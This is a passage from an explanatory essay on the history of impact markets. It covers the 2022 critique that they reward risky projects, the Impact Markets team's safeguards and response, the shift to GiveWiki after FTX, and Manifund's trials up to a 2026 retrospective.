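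Compulsory insurance would deal with the missing losses more completely. Under a proposal that one commenter credited to someone called Stefan, anyone selling a certificate would need a policy covering the full cost of any harm. A trusted board would assess the harm afterwards, and insurers would have to predict it when setting their premiums. The $50,000 project has an expected harm of $600,000, so a fair premium would be at least that much, and nobody would pay that to sell a certificate worth $100,000.

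It would be hard to get people to buy the insurance early enough. Another commenter gave the example of Bob, whose project has a 50% chance of saving one person and a 50% chance of killing two. Bob will only want to sell the certificate if the project succeeds, and by then he knows that nobody died, so insurance would cost almost nothing. For the price to reflect the original risk, he would have to buy it before starting, when few people are even thinking about selling their impact. Otherwise, a central body would have to work out the original risk of every project, which would take a lot of work.

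Drescher loved the insurance idea, partly because it might also improve the incentives of the auditors who would check certificates. But an insurer can't pay out more than it owns, and after an existential catastrophe there may be nobody left to make a claim.

### Paying people to expose bad projects

The team also wanted to pay people for finding harmful projects that the curators had missed. Someone who published an exposé of such a project could issue a certificate for the exposé and sell it to a retro funder who wanted the market to do well. This would give critics a reason to speak up, which Ofer had said people rarely do, and nobody would have to borrow certificates or bet on a price.

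Exposés work best against fraud and against risks that an outsider can discover early. In Drescher's self-critical dialogue, the market stops rewarding similar projects after an exposé, and the imagined Ofer objects that the harm has already been done. An exposé can also spread the information that made the project dangerous.

### Would traders move to a laxer market?

All of these rules burden investors or issuers, so a rival platform could attract them by having fewer rules. One commenter who supported the team expected someone to open an exchange that charged a small fee and required no collateral, and expected traders to move there because they could make more money. Ofer had raised the same problem with curation months earlier, and Drescher called it "a big worry of mine". Drescher had considered making everyone pay into the pot, but decided that this would give people who disliked the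 jury another reason to build their own platform.

Another commenter replied that traders might move but charities wouldn't, and that without altruistic final buyers the certificates would be worthless. This persuaded the first commenter, but the second commenter then questioned their own argument, since most charities and governments don't share effective altruists' concern about unlikely catastrophes. If the careful market banned most basic AI work, a rival with a different way of estimating harm could open, find sincere buyers and outgrow it. The second commenter wasn't sure how many people would be charitable enough to want an impact market and able to understand one, yet unconcerned about such risks.

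## What did the Impact Markets team change, and what happened next?

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt thought launching an impact market was probably net-negative at the time, though they weren't very sure. They did not want research on impact markets to stop, and said that a market with a reliable way around the problem could be very valuable. Until someone found a reliable solution, they had four demands.

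Impact markets should not be decentralised, because nobody could then control them or shut them down. They should not list certificates for risky work, especially work on the market itself, such as recruiting careless retroactive funders. Nobody should launch a market without at least a weak consensus in the effective altruism community, because the decision to launch is itself subject to the unilateralist's curse. Funders should never pay retroactively for building impact markets.

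### Why the builders should not be paid afterwards

The last demand applies the critics' argument to the market's own founders. If their market does a lot of good, they can hope to sell the credit for a large sum, but if it does a lot of harm, they don't lose a large sum. They also decide whether to launch, which funders to invite, which certificates to delete and what to tell newcomers. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Ofer and Cotton-Barratt wanted to keep money out of those decisions however careful the founders were, because people deceive themselves when they could get rich. They wanted retro funders to promise never to buy credit for work on setting up the market, and the community to disapprove of anyone who tried to sell it. The team's March paper had promised each of the two critics 1% of its impact, so they were also asking for their own shares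 to become unsellable.

Ofer saw the same conflict in any decision to close a market. Closing a successful one would wipe out certificates that people had spent time and money on, and an owner with a stake in the market would find it even harder to close. Drescher thought the team could close a market more gently by accepting no new certificates, finishing the contests already running and letting people export their records. Ofer replied that exported records would help another team open a replacement.

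Drescher had answered the charge of bias earlier that spring, before the contest began. The founders would get a windfall if impact markets succeeded, whether the markets were good or bad for the world, and nothing if they failed. Drescher concluded that they had no clear financial reason to build something harmful. They also had no clear financial reason to avoid doing so, however, which was the critics' complaint. Drescher's better argument was that the team had already found potential funders who cared about Attributed Impact, so dropping the safeguards would mean starting again with different funders. Drescher admitted that the team could still lose business by prioritizing safety, for example if it had to turn away an amoral funder.

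### The team's answer

The team replied to the critique in June 2022. Some of what it described already existed, some was a promise, and some was only an offer:

| Demand | Already in place | Promised | Only offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decentralised market | A website on a server the team could switch off | Talks with blockchain groups about the risks | |
| No certificates for risky work | The ability to hide or delete any certificate | A regular working group on reducing risk | A curation committee including both critics; hiding certificates until the team approved them |
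| No launch without consensus | | Seeking advice from five well-known figures; no new contest in July | Following a process for reaching consensus before the next contest, if someone proposed one |
| No retroactive pay for building markets | | Never entering its own certificates in a contest it judged | Keeping its own work on impact markets out of other contests; excluding all certificates about impact markets from future rounds |

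The critique explains little of the change in the first row, from a blockchain to an ordinary website. In summer 2021, Drescher originally planned to issue certificates as blockchain tokens, which would have avoided writing any code, and to build a curated marketplace on top. In March 2022 the team still expected a blockchain version to be "the culmination of our efforts one day", but by the time the contest opened in May, it was using an ordinary website. Drescher said in June that safety had been a core reason for the change, and that a blockchain also no longer looked much easier. Ofer was sceptical because the March paper listed three advantages of an ordinary website, none related to safety. He asked whether the controlled site was only a phase before a market that nobody could shut down.

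Drescher worried less about blockchain technology than about the people around it, many of whom valued decentralisation for its own sake. Any future work with blockchains would mostly involve joining existing projects to make them safer.

The team said it had already broken the proposed rule requiring consensus, because it had opened the market before anyone suggested the rule. It also said it didn't know how to measure a weak consensus. Drescher estimated that the founders had discussed the idea with perhaps hundreds of people in the community, and had received comments from staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Forum. Drescher had usually asked these people to look for flaws, and did not claim that they all approved.

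The team now planned to consult five people who, it said, had expressed interest in impact markets: Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, Scott Alexander, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. They could have given good advice on the design, but their approval would have been weak evidence of a consensus, since the team had picked them from people who were already interested.

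The critics wanted a general ban on certificates about impact markets, but this would have stopped the team from paying people who found problems with the market, which it wanted to do as a safeguard. The team had also already accepted some of these certificates for the current contest and didn't want to break that commitment. Ofer asked directly whether the team might build an impact market and then sell certificates for that work on the same market. Drescher addressed several of his other questions but not this one.

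### How the exchange ended

Dawn Drescher next tried to write out both sides of the argument, in the dialogue already quoted. This was an attempt at what people on the Forum call an intellectual Turing test, in which you describe an opponent's view so well that the opponent would accept it as their own.

The imagined Ofer raises the conflict of interest and suggests that the team might forget its caution as soon as a large cryptocurrency funder offered $1 million. In reply, Drescher mentions leaving a well-paid software job in Switzerland to work on this, and says the organisation is free to move to other work. Drescher does concede a point about a scheme the team had considered, in which AI companies that made enormous profits would use part of them to reward projects that ordinary retro funders had already rewarded. The imagined Ofer asks what would stop a company with bad aims from rewarding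 whomever it liked. "True. Nothing," Drescher replies, and offers to unpublish the proposal.

Ofer wrote that he did not endorse the words Drescher had attributed to him, and he replied to the team's original comment instead of correcting those words. Drescher then added a note at the top to tell readers that the attempt had failed.

Dony Christie offered to be the critics' contact on the team and asked how much various restrictions would reduce Ofer's concern. The market could exclude existential-risk topics for the rest of the year, until someone had modelled a mathematical remedy for distribution mismatch, or until the critics were satisfied with its curation. Christie also asked about a hypothetical permanent ban that worked perfectly, with or without a ban on projects to build up effective altruism. Christie was considering a ban on existential-risk topics for the current contest, but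 wanted an exception for two recent posts on AI risk, one by Yudkowsky and Christiano's response to it.

Ofer guessed that those two posts were net-positive, though he hadn't fully read them. He did not rate the options, because he first wanted to agree on the critique's central argument. This was reasonable, but it left the most specific compromise anyone had proposed unanswered. Christie, busy preparing a retreat and wrapping up the contest, then withdrew from the discussion for at least a week, citing its "high personal emotional cost".

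Another commenter supported roughly the compromise Christie had in mind. They thought that retroactive markets might be harmful for many existential-risk projects, but that better funding for education, health and coordination could leave humanity safer overall. On that view, the market should limit or exclude existential-risk projects and carry on with the rest.

### After FTX: from certificates to GiveWiki

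It isn't clear how much of the contest's $10,000 the team spent, whether the working group became a regular one, or what most of the five advisers said. Alexander, at least, took an interest and became one of only two funders the team attracted after several months of outreach and conference talks. The Future Fund lost its money when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Both funders then lost most of their money for retroactive funding, because it had depended on the Future Fund.

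By April 2023 the team had dropped certificates. Drescher (2023), in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*, gave three reasons. Funders were hard to find. Trading certificates was legal in the US only between accredited investors, and working out how to do even that could cost more than $100,000 in legal fees and still fail. Founders were reluctant to issue certificates without a strong promise of funding, because they had to describe their plans, agree on who the contributors were and promise never to sell overlapping credit.

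The market closed because it was expensive and had almost no buyers, not because of the danger of harmful projects, so its closure is weak evidence about whether the critics were right. Some of its safeguards added to its problems, since the rules against vague certificates and double selling created some of the paperwork that put founders off.

The replacement was GiveWiki, a public list of projects looking for donations. The team first called it AI Safety Impact Markets, and *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)* presents it as a charity evaluator for AI safety. In the FAQ, the team particularly invites projects on existential risk and risks of extreme suffering. The team therefore moved towards the field the critics most wanted to keep out of impact markets, but users of the new site could not buy or sell anything convertible into dollars.

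Donors on GiveWiki earned a score instead. For each project, the site worked out how much of the credit a donor deserved, with more for larger donations and for those that came before other people's. Evaluators scored the project once it was finished, and then

donor score = sum of (share of credit × project score)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor has 40% of the credit for a paper that scores 100 and 50% for another that scores −200. The donor's total is 40 − 100 = −60. With certificates, the same donor would have made money on the first paper and lost only the money they put into the second.

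Drescher planned for evaluators to consider harm. For a useful book, they would ask what they would have to pay to make it exist, and for a harmful one, what they would pay a fairy to undo it. If the site counted the second answer as a negative score, backing a harmful project would count against its backers. Drescher also expected the scores of several evaluators to average out in controversial cases. If one evaluator gave a project 100 and four gave it −100, its score would be −60, whereas in a market the one enthusiast could have set the price. GiveWiki therefore partly addressed two of the critics' main points, though the team had adopted it mostly for legal and practical reasons.

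These answers had gaps. People could apply for evaluation after finishing a project, so someone whose project had gone badly might not apply. The evaluators would mostly check that a book existed and that its author had put effort into it, which is not enough to spot a dangerous idea. Funders who disliked the standard scores could ask for a ranking based on their own, and then a single enthusiast would matter again. The team also hoped funders would give prizes to the top donors. Donors with scores of −60 and −6,000 would both win nothing, so a donor near the bottom could still gain by gambling.

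The screening was simpler. The team said it reviewed every project and removed any that seemed harmful, much as it had offered to do in June 2022. But it no longer required narrow descriptions, so people could post almost any plan in any format, including the plans of a whole charity, which Drescher had considered much too vague for a certificate. This vagueness is less of a concern when nobody can sell shares in the plan. The concern would grow if GiveWiki reached the later stages Drescher had in mind, where successful donors would first receive play money and eventually credits they could sell for dollars, as companies sell carbon credits.

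GiveWiki did not get past the first stage. By 2024 Drescher had found it very hard to interest donors or grantmakers. Most of the grantmakers in touch with the team had lost their funding in November 2022, others wanted to wait until the system was more mature, and many smaller donors could easily find good projects themselves. The team planned to keep the site running and wait until grantmakers again had more money than they knew how to spend.

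People interested in impact markets still came across the 2022 critique. *Link Collection*, a December 2023 reading list (Munn, 2023), linked to it and recommended Drescher's March paper for its coverage of benefits and risks.

### Manifund's trials

Manifund, a charity that grew out of the prediction market site Manifold, went further with actual trading. The Future Fund had given it $500,000 around April 2022, originally so that Manifold's users could donate their winnings. Alexander then wanted to run a small grants round as an impact market, and two people built the first version of the site in less than two weeks.

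The first round was about forecasting, which Alexander thought he and perhaps Manifold could judge. Forecasting was a safe choice because failed forecasting projects usually do little damage. For the same reason, the round could provide little evidence about whether investors would back dangerous projects, though it could test whether they were able to pick good ones. On 24 February 2023, a comment under the announcement linked to Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's critique.

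Manifund later opened its rounds to more people by paying investors in charitable dollars, which they could only give away. Its post *retro funder profile and manifund team recs acx grants 2024* named five possible buyers for one such round: the following year's ACX Grants (Alexander's own programme), the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a fund for animal welfare and one for building up effective altruism. Together they gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year. They would award prizes to successful projects a year later.

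This rule removes much of the incentive the critics feared, because someone who only wants to get rich has no use for charitable dollars. But an investor who cares mainly about animals could still back a reckless AI project in the hope of having more to give to animal charities. Their balance still can't fall below zero, however much harm the project does.

Having only five known buyers also helps. If each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving a lucky gamble, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 5%, compared with 63% for 100 funders. Investors in the earlier $50,000 example would need that chance to be above one half, so each of the five buyers would have to make the mistake about 13% of the time. That would be a poor record for a professional grantmaker, but perhaps a possible one in AI safety, where even the results are hard to judge.

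Manifund's main difficulty was the wait after investors had funded the first round, when the organisers had nothing else to do for six months while the projects ran. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, suggested they try regranting, in which chosen individuals give away a donor's money. They found a donor in mid-2023, and regranting and ordinary public applications became most of Manifund's work.

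### Manifund's assessment in 2026

In 2026 one of Manifund's founders looked back on this in *What happened to impact markets?* The author is almost certainly Austin Chen, who had defended impact markets in the 2022 discussion. The author had proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up.

The founder still considered impact markets the best known way to coordinate charitable giving on a large scale, and thought the new money entering philanthropy from AI made this a good time to return to them. But Manifund's plan to prove their value through small trials had not worked. Few people are good at picking early projects, and organising a market takes so much effort that a small one isn't worth the complication. This is a problem for the cautious approach that Drescher and Chen both favoured in 2022, of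 starting small and learning from experiments, because Manifund found that the small, safe trials weren't worth the effort.

The founder thought ordinary companies could provide many of the same benefits. A group doing charitable work could register as a company, sell shares to nonprofit funders and earn revenue from prizes or purchase commitments. Courts and investors already know how to handle shares, so nobody would need to invent a new kind of certificate. The founder preferred this to setting up a nonprofit by default. However, much of the best AI safety work already happens in nonprofits, and Manifund planned pretend-money demonstrations for them.

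Another Manifund post, *when you donate can matter more than where*, shows how such a calculation might work by treating donations to Timaeus, an AI safety research group, as if they were investments in a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Some of its people later helped found Resolution, which received $160 million in 2026. If Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit for that funding, its share is $32 million, about 53 times what it raised. Manifund's own $143,000 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regranting.

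This measures how good Manifund was at spotting a group that larger funders would later support, not how much good the group did, because the return depends on money raised. An early donation to an AI company that went on to raise billions would look excellent under the same method, even to someone who thought the company had made the world more dangerous.

The 2026 assessment doesn't mention harmful projects, and the comments below it were about other things. One commenter doubted that impact markets would fund much work that wouldn't have happened anyway, and thought people would have little incentive to do good work unless they were sure someone would pay for it. The commenter suggested limiting a market to, say, the graduates of one fellowship, or paying generously for work completed before an application. The founder liked both ideas but said Manifund had little money of its own to spend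 this way. He or she still hoped for one system that could assess and reward good work in every field.

Registering as a company wouldn't fix the omission, since a share, like a certificate, can't be worth less than zero. The founder also suggested, perhaps not entirely seriously, that the final buyer of impact would be God or a future superintelligent AI with good aims. Such an AI might be much better than any human funder at judging whether a gamble had been reasonable. But it would exist only if AI had turned out well, so an investor counting on it would still have no financial reason to worry about a project that made AI turn out badly.
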